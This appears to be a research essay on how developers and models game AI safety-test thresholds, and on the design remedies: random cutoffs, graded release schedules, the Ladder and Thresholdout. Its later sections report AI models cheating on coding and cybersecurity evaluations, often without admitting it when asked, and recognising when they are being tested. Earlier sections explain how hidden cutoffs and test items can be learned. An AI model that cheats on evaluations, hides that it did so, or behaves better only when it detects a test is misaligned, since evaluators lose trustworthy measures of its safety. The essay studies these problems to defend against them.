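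For stakes of 60, this means a standard of 100, with the chance of passing falling by 1/30 for each point below it. Developers of safe models game their scores up to 100 and pass. Unsafe models between 70 and 80 keep their original scores and pass at most a third of the time, which causes only about 1.7 errors. But the developers of the twenty models between 80 and 100 spend a total of 400 on cosmetic gains, nearly seven times the value of a release.

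The rule leaves all these developers indifferent between gaming and not gaming, and Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that they do whatever is best for the evaluator. If the unsafe ones also gamed, all ten models between 70 and 80 would pass, as they would under a fixed, published cutoff of 100.

At stakes of 300, even the top score can't guarantee a pass. Suppose all scores from 0 to 100 are equally common, and the evaluator values each released model at its score minus 80. The random cutoff then lets a model with a perfect score pass only 27% of the time, because better odds would attract too many unsafe models. A regulator would probably find that hard to defend. A random cutoff is a plausible defense when stakes are moderate or gaming is expensive, but not when a release is worth hundreds of times the cost of a cosmetic point.

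### Repeated tries

A model that scores 78 has a 40% chance of passing a cutoff drawn uniformly from 70 to 90. If its developer can submit it three times and the evaluator draws a new cutoff each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The chance is the same if three evaluators draw cutoffs independently and approval from any one of them is enough.

Extra tries also make gaming worthwhile again. Near the bottom of the band, three tries almost triple the chance of passing, so each extra point is worth almost three times as much. The band then has to be three times as wide to stop gaming, or 15 points instead of 5 in the example with stakes of 10.

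The evaluator could keep the same cutoff for every attempt by the same model. An unchanged model would then always get the same result, but the developer could use each failure to narrow down the cutoff. If a model fails at 78 under a band from 77.5 to 82.5, the cutoff must be in the remaining 4.5 points. Each of those points is worth 2.2 to the developer and costs 2, so gaming is worthwhile after a single failure. With a band from 70 to 90, it is worthwhile only after a failure above 85. An evaluator that allows resubmission therefore needs a band wider than the minimum, as well as a limit on attempts.

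According to *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration uses a related safeguard, usually requiring two successful drug trials or one that meets a stricter standard. An ineffective drug has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one trial by luck, and about a 0.06% chance of succeeding in two. If a company could run twenty trials and report only the best, the chance would be 40%. Requiring two passes on the safety test would cut the chance of passing from 40% to 16% for the model at 78, but also from 60% to 36% for a safe model at 82.

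Developers can also test many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and submit the one that scores highest. If ten checkpoints are equally safe, the best score on a 400-question test with a standard error of 2 points will be about 3 points above their true level on average. If the evaluator uses the same questions, a model with a true level of 78 will score about 81, which raises its chance of passing under the 70–90 band from 40% to 55%.

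The random cutoff doesn't discourage developers from testing several checkpoints and submitting the luckiest. With stakes of 10, it makes each point worth 0.5, and testing ten checkpoints may cost a large laboratory far less than that per point gained. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new questions solves the problem, because a checkpoint that was lucky on one set is no more likely than the others to be lucky on the next. Noise deters gaming only when the developer can't see it in advance, since otherwise the developer can keep testing checkpoints until one gets a lucky score.

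The order of events therefore matters as much as the width of the band. The evaluator should publish the band and the odds, take a fixed copy of the model, and only then draw the questions and the cutoff. It should make one draw per model, because if several models shared a cutoff, later developers could learn about it from earlier results. Near-identical checkpoints have to count as the same model, or a developer could get more draws by renaming them. Resubmission should be rare and require a substantial change to the model. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance so that it can set the width of the band to match.

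## The case for graded consequences

A graded schedule, under which a slightly better score earns a slightly wider release, needs no randomization. Economists have compared sudden jumps with gradual changes in taxation, where they have records of how people behaved before and after a government removed the jumps. Research on AI evaluations lacks comparable records.

### Notches and kinks in Pakistan's income tax

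When a tax rate rises at a threshold, the higher rate can apply to everything a person earns (a notch) or only to the income above the threshold (a kink). Ordinary tax brackets are kinks, so earning a little more never leaves anyone worse off.

Pakistan's tax brackets were notches, meaning that crossing a threshold raised the rate on all of a person's income. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one rupee over that amount added about 7,500 rupees to the tax bill. Someone earning 305,000 rupees would have taken home more if they had earned only 300,000.

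In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an early version of a 2013 article, Kleven and Waseem (2012) examined about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. They counted the returns in narrow income bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the areas around the notches, to estimate what the counts would have been without notches. A surplus of returns just below a notch is bunching, and a shortfall just above it shows where the extra returns came from. Almost 60% of self-employed taxpayers reported incomes in even thousands, and the notches also fell on round numbers, so Kleven and Waseem analyzed the rest separately to avoid mistaking rounding for a response to the tax.

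The self-employed bunched below every notch, cutting their reported income by 5–15% to get under it. Yet they responded only weakly to ordinary changes in tax rates. Kleven and Waseem estimate that letting a self-employed person keep 10% more of each extra rupee would raise reported income by only about 1–3%.

Many taxpayers didn't respond to the notches. In a range just above each notch, anyone could have worked less and taken home more by lowering their income to the threshold. Between 50% and 80% of the self-employed in that range stayed there, as did about 90% of wage earners. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make this mistake. An AI laboratory with a policy team would presumably make it rarely, so the tax records may understate how strongly developers would respond to a notch.

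In 2008, Pakistan offered wage earners an alternative schedule with kinks and let them pay whichever tax was lower. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, except for a small amount at 500,000 rupees, where another jump remained because many people below that income didn't have to file a return. At the new kinks, Kleven and Waseem found slight bunching, statistically indistinguishable from none, even though the rate on income above them was as high as 60%.

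The reform was not a clean experiment, because Pakistan moved the thresholds at the same time and about a fifth of the people who would have saved money under the kinked schedule didn't use it. With more time, taxpayers might also have learned to respond to the kinks. Still, the result is in the expected direction. Taxpayers have much less reason to stop exactly at a kink, where the last rupee costs a fraction of a rupee, than at a notch, where it costs thousands.

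The study also separates real changes in earnings from misreporting. Employers report wages independently, and the bunching in those reports was about two thirds as large as the bunching in taxable income. So most of the wage earners who bunched had probably reduced their earnings rather than hidden income. For safety scores, a second, unannounced test would serve the same purpose as the employer's report.

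### Fuel-economy ratings

Car manufacturers are a closer match for AI developers than taxpayers are, because they employ engineers who can design a product to hit a specific number. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) examines how manufacturers responded to mandatory fuel-economy labels and to the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which changes in steps with a car's fuel-economy rating. In both cases, manufacturers manipulated the ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment.

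If a fuel economy label prints whole numbers, a car rated at 21.4 miles per gallon shows 21 and one rated at 21.5 shows 22, so a difference of 0.1 miles per gallon looks to the buyer like a full mile per gallon. Similarly, an evaluator that grades the consequences of a safety score but publishes the score as a letter or a rounded number restores the notch for any developer that cares about its reputation. The AILuminate benchmark has this problem because it gives a single top-level grade.

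Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, finds notches in a wide range of tax policies and asks why they persist. They probably persist partly because a single threshold is easy to explain and administer, which is also true for a safety test.

### When each point costs more than the last

The examples so far mostly assume that every cosmetic point takes the same effort to gain. Under that assumption, a wide enough band stops gaming completely, because no point is worth the effort. In practice, the first few points are probably easier to gain than later ones. A developer can start by fixing the format of a model's answers and must then look for less obvious tricks.

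Suppose that adding g cosmetic points takes g²/2 units of effort. One point takes 0.5 units, two take 2 and four take 8. Passing is worth 10 units of effort, as before, and there is one model at each whole-number score.

With a published line at 80, gaming is profitable for developers whose models score up to about 4.5 points below it. The developers of the models at 76, 77, 78 and 79 add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, for a total of 10 points of inflation at a cost of 15. The developer of the model at 75 would have to spend 12.5 for a reward of 10, so it adds no points.

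Now suppose the evaluator uses a graded schedule from 70 to 90, which makes each point worth 0.5. After a developer has inflated its score by g points, further inflation costs g per point, so it stops at half a point, beyond which the added cost would exceed the added benefit. By then it has gained 0.25 at a cost of 0.125. If twenty developers with models scoring from 70 to 89 each do this, total inflation is again 10 points, but the total cost is only 2.5.

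| Rule | Models whose scores rise | Points added to each | Total inflation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 80 | 76 to 79 | 1 to 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Schedule from 70 to 90 | 70 to 89 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Schedule from 60 to 100 | 60 to 99 | 0.25 | 10 | 1.25 |

Doubling the width of the schedule halves the amount each developer adds but doubles the number of developers who add it, so the total stays the same. A random cutoff over the same range would produce the same numbers if developers don't mind risk. When adding the first fraction of a point takes almost no effort, no schedule is gradual enough to stop gaming altogether.

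The schedule distributes the inflation differently. With the line, models whose true scores are 76, 77, 78, 79 and 80 all show 80, and the evaluator can't tell them apart. Under the schedule from 70 to 90, they show 76.5, 77.5 and so on, which keeps them in the right order. An evaluator that can estimate the half point of inflation can correct for it by starting and ending the schedule half a point higher. Developers will still add the half point, because a model without it would look worse than it is, and the 2.5 is still wasted.

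This correction works only if gaming is about equally hard for everyone. A developer that can game with a tenth of the usual effort adds 5 points under the same schedule. Its model with a real score of 76 then scores 81 and overtakes a model with a real score of 80, which scores 80.5. Subtracting the same amount from both doesn't change their order. The schedule still limits the inflation, because this developer could have added 14 points to reach a fixed threshold.

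Rising costs also reduce the damage that flatter rules do to real safety work. Suppose r points of real improvement cost r², twice as much as the same number of cosmetic points. Developers will then add one real point for every two cosmetic ones. With the line at 80, the developers of models scoring 75 to 79 add 15 points between them, of which 5 are real. Under the schedule from 70 to 90, twenty developers each add half a cosmetic point and a quarter of a real one, which again makes 5 real points in total. Half of that real improvement comes from models that already score 80 or more, which their developers had no reason to improve when there was only the line at 80. But if even the smallest real improvement is expensive, as when a developer has to retrain the model, developers still make none under the schedule.

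### High stakes

When passing is worth 300 and each cosmetic point costs 2, no band that fits on a 100-point test stops gaming. Grading works better when each additional point costs more than the last. If g points cost g²/2, a published line at 80 leads developers to inflate every score between about 55 and 80 up to the line. Spreading the reward evenly from 0 to 100 makes each point worth 3, so each developer adds about 3 points and the ranking barely changes.

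However, this schedule gives two fifths of a full release to a model that scores 40. If the evaluator confines the schedule to scores between 70 and 90, each point is worth 15, and the developers of all models between 75 and 90 push their scores to 90, so the scores bunch again at a higher point. When the stakes are high, an evaluator using a graded schedule can't both keep the scores informative and give nothing to the worst models.

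### Tiers are smaller notches

Few regulators use a continuous schedule. The Federal Reserve's stress capital buffer comes close, since it rises with the losses a bank would suffer in a hypothetical recession. Most regulators use tiers, and each boundary between tiers is a notch.

In the earlier example, with a constant cost of 2 per cosmetic point and stakes of 10, a single line has a reach of 5 points. If the evaluator splits the release into four steps, at 75, 80, 85 and 90, each worth 2.5, gaming is worthwhile only within 1.25 points of a step. The four steps together affect the same share of models as the single line, but no model rises by more than 1.25 points or one tier. With models spread evenly, total spending on gaming falls from 25 to about 6.

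Tiers also work well with a noisy test. If the consequence is split into four equal steps, each step is worth only a quarter of the total, so the noise that just deters gaming at a single threshold is enough to deter it at nearly four times the stakes.

### AI chips and the export limits

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under these rules, a chip designer wants a low score, because a chip below the limits can be sold in China. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the original rule set a performance threshold of 4,800, based on how many operations a chip can carry out per second, and a separate limit on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made products for China that stayed under the second limit. Export Compliance Daily identifies them as the A800 and H800.

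This was legal, but it was clearly threshold gaming. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia had complied with the rule while giving up little of the capability it was meant to restrict.

In October 2023, the bureau dropped the limit on data exchange and divided data-center chips into tiers based on both performance and performance density, which is performance divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters.

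| Data-center chip | Rule for export to China |
|---|---|
| Performance of 4,800 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more | Full license, usually refused |
| Performance from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Expedited license, with an application at least 25 days before shipment |
| Anything lower | No license under this rule |

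A designer can still make a chip fall just below a tier's threshold. For example, a chip with a performance of 2,300 and 600 square millimeters of logic has a density of 3.83, which puts it in the middle tier. If the designer spreads the same performance over 720 square millimeters, perhaps by adding on-chip memory, the density falls to 3.19 and the chip needs no license. The extra silicon costs money, but the chip is no less powerful. The bureau closed one obvious route by measuring whole circuit boards, so a company can't escape the limits by mounting several weaker chips together.

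The 2023 rule also varied the consequences by buyer. In CSET's examples, the government would probably refuse to license Nvidia's H100 for a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but approve it for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. It would decide case by case for a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company.

Nvidia also designed the H20 chip to comply with the export rules. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025) reports that the government restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, and that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By July, officials had assured Nvidia that it would get licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip", so the H20's changing status is weak evidence about whether the tiers were well placed.

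The H20 seems to have been a real concession. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, it is much less capable than the H200, a chip from the same generation that was off limits to China at the time. The tiers may not have caused this reduction, because the bureau had also replaced a poor measure with a better one. A single threshold based on performance and density might have had the same effect.

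Tiers added complexity to rules that companies already found hard to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records a complaint that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version, and that other firms might restrict legitimate trade to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified some of the calculations.

In December 2025, the government began to vary the conditions of sale more than the chip. It agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers but still barred the newer Blackwell generation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that took effect in January 2026. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, each buyer had to follow screening procedures, and a third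 party in the United States had to test the chips. A 25% tariff applied to the chips when they entered the United States on the way to China.

These conditions show that a government can grant permission by degree, through volume, price and the choice of customer. But officials decide each application separately, so the conditions don't form a graded schedule. A designer can't work out what terms a slightly weaker chip would get, so the conditions create no smooth incentive.

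Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. On November 17, it said that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. China had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The day before Nvidia's announcement, the US government had moved to limit sales to foreign data centers that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. CSET had pointed out the remote-access gap in 2023. A company that can rent a chip abroad doesn't need to import one, whichever tier the chip is in.

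### Smooth and bumpy laws

Legal scholars have reached a similar view of thresholds by a different route. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), law professor Adam Kolber calls a law smooth if a small change in what someone did leads to a small change in the consequence, as a dimmer switch gradually changes the light. He calls a law bumpy if a small change can make no difference or a very large one, as with an ordinary switch. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), Kolber argues that the leading theories of punishment are smooth while the law itself often isn't. If people deserve punishment in proportion to the harm they cause or to their blame for it, and both vary by degree, then sentences should vary by degree too.

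Rule-makers' mistakes are a reason to grade consequences even if nobody games the rule. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber 2020) explains that when a great deal depends on which side of a line someone falls, a small error in placing the line can badly distort the outcome. In criminal law, such an error can mean decades of unnecessary imprisonment.

An evaluator of AI models is likely to misplace its threshold, since nobody knows exactly which score shows that a model is safe enough. Suppose it sets the threshold at 80 when the right place was 82. Ignoring gaming, the two models between 80 and 82 get full releases when they should get nothing. With a 20-point schedule centered on 80 instead of 82, nearly every model in the range gets a tenth of a release too much. The total error is still two full releases, but grading spreads it across many models, as it does with inflation, so no single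 model gets a badly wrong result.

Eisenberg notes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* that the law values predictability as well as proportionality. A published schedule is as definite as a sharp line. If the fine is $10 for every mile per hour over the limit, drivers know exactly what they will pay. For a developer whose score may vary by a couple of points between tests, a schedule is more predictable than a sharp line, because bad luck can take away only a small part of the release.

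### Partial permission for models that should get none

The main objection to grading is that it deliberately gives something to models that ought to fail, such as the 4 out of 10 that goes to a model at 78. Kolber's argument suggests a reply. If risk falls gradually as the score rises, rather than dropping suddenly at 80, a model at 78 is only slightly more dangerous than one at 82, and it is hard to see why the second should get everything and the first nothing. A regulator can also vary more than the number of customers. It could allow the model at 78 to be released under closer monitoring or stricter limits on what users may ask. If those safeguards make up for the two missing points, the release isn't a mistake. OpenAI's restricted-access program for GPT-5.5 was a step in this direction, and laboratories also release models in stages.

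Whether a partial release does only partial harm depends on who gets access. Suppose there are ten possible customers, three of them would misuse the model, and any one of the three could do all the damage. Under a random cutoff, the model at 78 has a 40% chance of a full release, and so of harm. If the graded schedule instead gives access to four customers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is 83%, about twice the risk under the random cutoff. A developer that can't tell which customers are dangerous therefore has little reason to prefer a partial release. But if the developer vets its customers and admits the most trustworthy first, the first four may include none of the three, and grading is then far safer.

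An evaluator that won't accept any release below 80 can also start the schedule there. If cosmetic points cost a constant 2 each, a schedule that rises from no release at 80 to a full release at 85 is just wide enough to stop gaming, and no model below 80 gets anything. The five safe models between 80 and 85 lose half of their releases on average, which is a real loss to their customers. But the honest developer of a model at 81 gets a fifth of a release, and would have got nothing under a published line at 85. If gaming by g points costs g²/2 instead, models less than a point below 80 can still get a small release by gaming.

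This solution requires the smallest permission to be very small. A developer can't partially publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, because it can't take back copies that people have downloaded. Even a limited release may be worth a lot to a company that needs to show investors a product. If the smallest possible release is worth 4 out of 10, the schedule has to start with a notch of that size, and developers will game from 2 points below it. The evaluator can allow for this by moving the starting point up to 82, as it would with any published line, and grade only the permissions that come after it.

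## Can an optimizer learn the hidden rule?

Hidden cutoffs and hidden questions work only while the optimizer (whatever process is searching for a higher score) can't learn them. Graded schedules don't depend on secrecy, and neither do random cutoffs that the evaluator hasn't drawn yet.

The optimizer is often a developer's staff, who submit successive versions and study the results. They can learn only from what the evaluator reports. The optimizer can also be a training or selection process that drifts toward whatever passes, without anyone intending it. Training can learn from any score that feeds back into the model, even one that no person reads. The model itself can also be the optimizer, if it recognizes a test and behaves better during it. Such a model may not need past results.

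### Locating a hidden cutoff

Suppose a secret cutoff lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and a developer can prepare versions of a model with known scores. The developer first submits a version that scores 50. If it fails, the cutoff is higher, so the developer tries 75. If it passes, the developer tries 25. Each pass/fail result halves the range in which the cutoff could lie, so seven results narrow it from 100 points to less than one point.

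Gaming becomes worthwhile well before that. With stakes of 10 and a gaming cost of 2 per point, the range only has to be narrower than 5 points. A developer that initially knows only that the cutoff is between 70 and 90 can narrow the range that far with three answers.

Noise in the scores slows the search. If a model's scores vary around its true score with a standard deviation of 2 points, and its true score is one point above the cutoff, it fails about 31% of the time. The developer could submit it nine times, with new questions each time, and use the majority result, which would be right about 89% of the time. At nine submissions per step, the last few steps of the search could take dozens of submissions.

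The evaluator can also limit attempts. A laboratory that submits four models a year needs almost two years to collect seven answers by itself. But it can also learn from competitors' releases, because each release shows that a model passed, and anyone with access to that model can estimate its score. Moving the cutoff restarts the search, but Shao and colleagues showed that revising a secret rule often causes mistakes.

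### What past draws reveal

If every model gets a new random cutoff, developers can learn only the band the cutoffs are drawn from and the odds of each cutoff. This knowledge is harmless as long as the band is at least V/c wide and the draws are uniform and independent.

An official who picks numbers that only feel random could break the second condition. Suppose the published band runs from 70 to 90, but nine draws in ten fall between 79 and 81. Each point gained in that range costs the developer 2 but raises the chance of passing by 45 percentage points, which is worth 4.5. Gaming therefore becomes worthwhile again once the developer has seen enough results to notice the pattern.

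Knowing the usual mix of randomly drawn questions is likewise harmless only if that mix matches the hazards that matter.

### Gaining points without seeing the answers

A hidden set of questions is much harder to learn completely than a hidden cutoff, because every question has its own answer. But a developer can raise its score without learning most of the answers.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this for Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants receive the test items without the correct labels and submit a list of predicted labels. Kaggle scores each list on part of the items and posts the result on a public leaderboard. With yes-or-no labels, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

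1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the combined list.

A random list is right about half the time, but some lists score slightly higher by chance. With 4,000 hidden labels, the kept lists average about 50.6%. Each one is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given item, and a majority vote adds up these small advantages while most of the errors cancel out. By a rough calculation, the combined list scores about 57% after 400 random submissions and about 61% after 1,000. The best single list out of 400 would score only about 52%.

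The gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden labels. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The combined list appeared to do much better than chance on those 4,000 but got only about half of the other 8,000 right. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which gave no protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works with any rounding finer than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here.

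An AI developer usually submits a model rather than a list of answers, so it can't copy this procedure exactly. But a team that tries a hundred small changes and keeps those that raise a hidden score is doing something similar, perhaps with good intentions, because some of those changes will have raised the score only by chance on those particular questions.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. Their method, the Ladder, uses a fixed step, such as 5 percentage points:

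1. Score the new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than the step, report the new score, rounded to the nearest step, and record it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a step of 5 points, a score can improve only about twenty times between 0 and 100%, however many submissions the entrant makes. Otherwise, the entrant learns only that the latest submission wasn't much better. Random lists become nearly useless because most of them produce the same answer.

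The guarantee covers the gap between the score on the leaderboard and the true quality of the entrant's best submission so far. With a suitable step, the worst-case gap is roughly proportional to

**(log k / n)^(1/3)**

while the attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces a gap proportional to (k/n)^(1/2). The logarithm makes a large difference when k is large, since going from 1,000 submissions to a million only doubles it. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2), even if entrants choose all their submissions in advance.

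The guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the explicit bound still allows an error of more than 20 percentage points. The leaderboard error was much smaller in the simulation, where it stayed within what luck alone would produce in the best of k random lists, about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists.

The simulation used a version of the Ladder that calculates its step automatically. A new submission must beat the best earlier one by at least one standard error of the difference between them. For example, if two models disagree on 10% of 400 questions, the new one has to score about 1.6 points higher. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it does not account for what entrants have already learned from earlier results.

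They also tried this version on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting (fitting to the particular test items instead of the underlying task), so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants but doesn't show whether it stops cheating.

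Later work found two weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant uses. If a company submitted through ten subsidiaries, the test would have to be ten times as long. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. Hidden test sets in AI can be as small as the 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2.

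The Ladder also has a drawback as a release test. When a developer submits a worse model, the Ladder reports the earlier, better score. This does no harm in a contest, where only an entrant's best submission counts. But an evaluator deciding on a release has to judge the current model, and if the evaluator refuses it, the developer learns something the Ladder would have hidden.

### The reusable holdout

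Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, for cases where the developer has public data of the same kind as the hidden data. Their method, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. Score the submission on both the public and the hidden data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a set tolerance plus a little random noise, report the public score.
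3. Otherwise, report the hidden score with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

If a developer's public score holds up on the hidden data, the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. The evaluator reveals a number from the hidden data only when the developer has overfitted the public data, and the noise in that number limits how much the developer can learn from it about any single item. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of submissions can then grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of overfitted submissions grows no faster than about the square of that size.

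They tested the danger and the remedy on random data. Each of 20,000 records had 10,000 meaningless attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict new labels correctly more than half the time. Half of the records were hidden. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to match the label in the public half, checked them against the hidden half, and combined the best 500. When the hidden half was used in the ordinary way, measured accuracy was over 63% on that half but 50% on new data. The hidden half gave an inflated score because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

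With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. It also didn't prevent real progress: when Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Again, the proof requires far more data than the experiment used. Suppose an evaluator wants scores accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, over 1,000 submissions, up to ten of which overfit. Read literally, the theorem requires about 70 million hidden items. Dwork and colleagues note that they didn't intend the settings in the proof for direct use.

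Their other method, SparseValidate, is closer to a release test because it gives only yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a model's accuracy reaches a certain level. It also limits the number of yes answers. Suppose an unsafe model built without any feedback has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, and the evaluator stops after the first pass. A developer that has failed nine times has received only "no" answers, so it has learned very little about the hidden questions. The developer's chance of getting an unsafe model through in ten attempts is at most 1%.

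Giving developers only pass/fail answers thus protects hidden questions fairly well but protects a hidden cutoff poorly. A developer can locate a cutoff with seven answers, because it has only one number to find and can choose submissions that narrow it down.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

These attacks are possible, but researchers who looked for overfitting on widely used tests found less than they expected. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) made a new test set for an image-recognition benchmark that others had reused for years. Accuracy dropped by 4% to 10% on the new set. Newer models lost less than older ones, even though their designers had more past results to learn from. The drop therefore probably came from slight differences between the new images and the old ones rather than from years of reuse.

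*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports the same pattern on a larger benchmark. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little sign of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, although some competitions show large gaps. To explain the limited overfitting, Blum and Hardt suggest that entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

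This evidence may be too reassuring for release tests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand items. Many safety tests have far fewer. Kaggle entrants also gain little by overfitting the public leaderboard, because a separate private set determines the final ranking. A developer has more to gain, because a lucky score on the release test itself can get the model released.

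When the goal is a high reported score, repeated submission can help a lot even if the submitter learns nothing about the test, because the submitter can select the luckiest result. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and a model with a 100-point lead normally wins about 64% of comparisons. Trials on the real leaderboard also produced gains, even with identical models.

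### Why a hidden score isn't hidden from training

Developers use scores to improve models as well as to judge them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grading program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Suppose the grading program secretly deducts points for certain phrases. Attempts that avoid those phrases score higher, so training makes the phrases rarer, even if no engineer has read the rule and nobody has told the model about it.

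A secret cutoff can shape a model in the same way. If attempts that score above 80 earn a reward and those below 80 earn none, training pushes the model toward whatever gets it past 80, even if the staff don't know the number.

Selecting models by a hidden score has a weaker version of this effect. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints this way reveals as much information as about three pass/fail answers (log₂ 10 is 3.3). A team that does this thirty times gets as much information as about a hundred pass/fail answers would give, even if it isn't trying to learn the test. But *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for good training settings and found no overfitting to the data that guided the search in about 60% of them.

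As *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* notes, an evaluation can provide feedback for training or screen out unsuitable systems. A test used for training feedback soon becomes unreliable for screening. The developer therefore needs separate tests for training and screening, and the evaluator should run the hidden screening test only on the finished model. Even then, a developer that retrains a failed model and resubmits it is feeding the test result back into training, though much more slowly.

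### Models that cheat on tests

Training sometimes rewards unintended shortcuts, a problem known as reward hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, warns in *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* that models may then use similar shortcuts when someone tests them. CAISI counts any solution that defeats the purpose of a task as cheating, whatever the model "intended", because evaluators care whether the score still measures the right thing.

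Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched records of its past coding and cybersecurity tests in 2025 for solutions of this kind. They sorted what they found into cases where the model got hold of an answer and cases where it satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task.

| Test | Kind of cheating | Share of test records with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Found an answer | 0.3% |
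| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Found an answer | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Satisfied the grader only | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | Satisfied the grader only | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed some cases. Most are small, but even 4.8% is enough to move a model from 78 to above 80. Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, CAISI found that every model tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the task, and none succeeded.

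The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models about the cheating didn't help much, because they often didn't mention it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models have also tried to work out how an evaluator would score them.

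It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend among its five models. In an experiment cited by CAISI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and the more capable models generally cheated more. The tasks may explain the difference, since models could pass them only by cheating.

Keeping secrets from the developer doesn't help with any of this, because the model has to see a question to answer it. But the evaluator can still hide part of the scoring. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends extra checks that the model doesn't know about, along with reviews of test records and limits on internet access. The extra checks are a small held-out test inside each task, and they stay useful only as long as their results aren't used in training.

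### Models that recognize a test

A model can also score well by behaving better when it recognizes a test, without breaking any rule. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of ordinary use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

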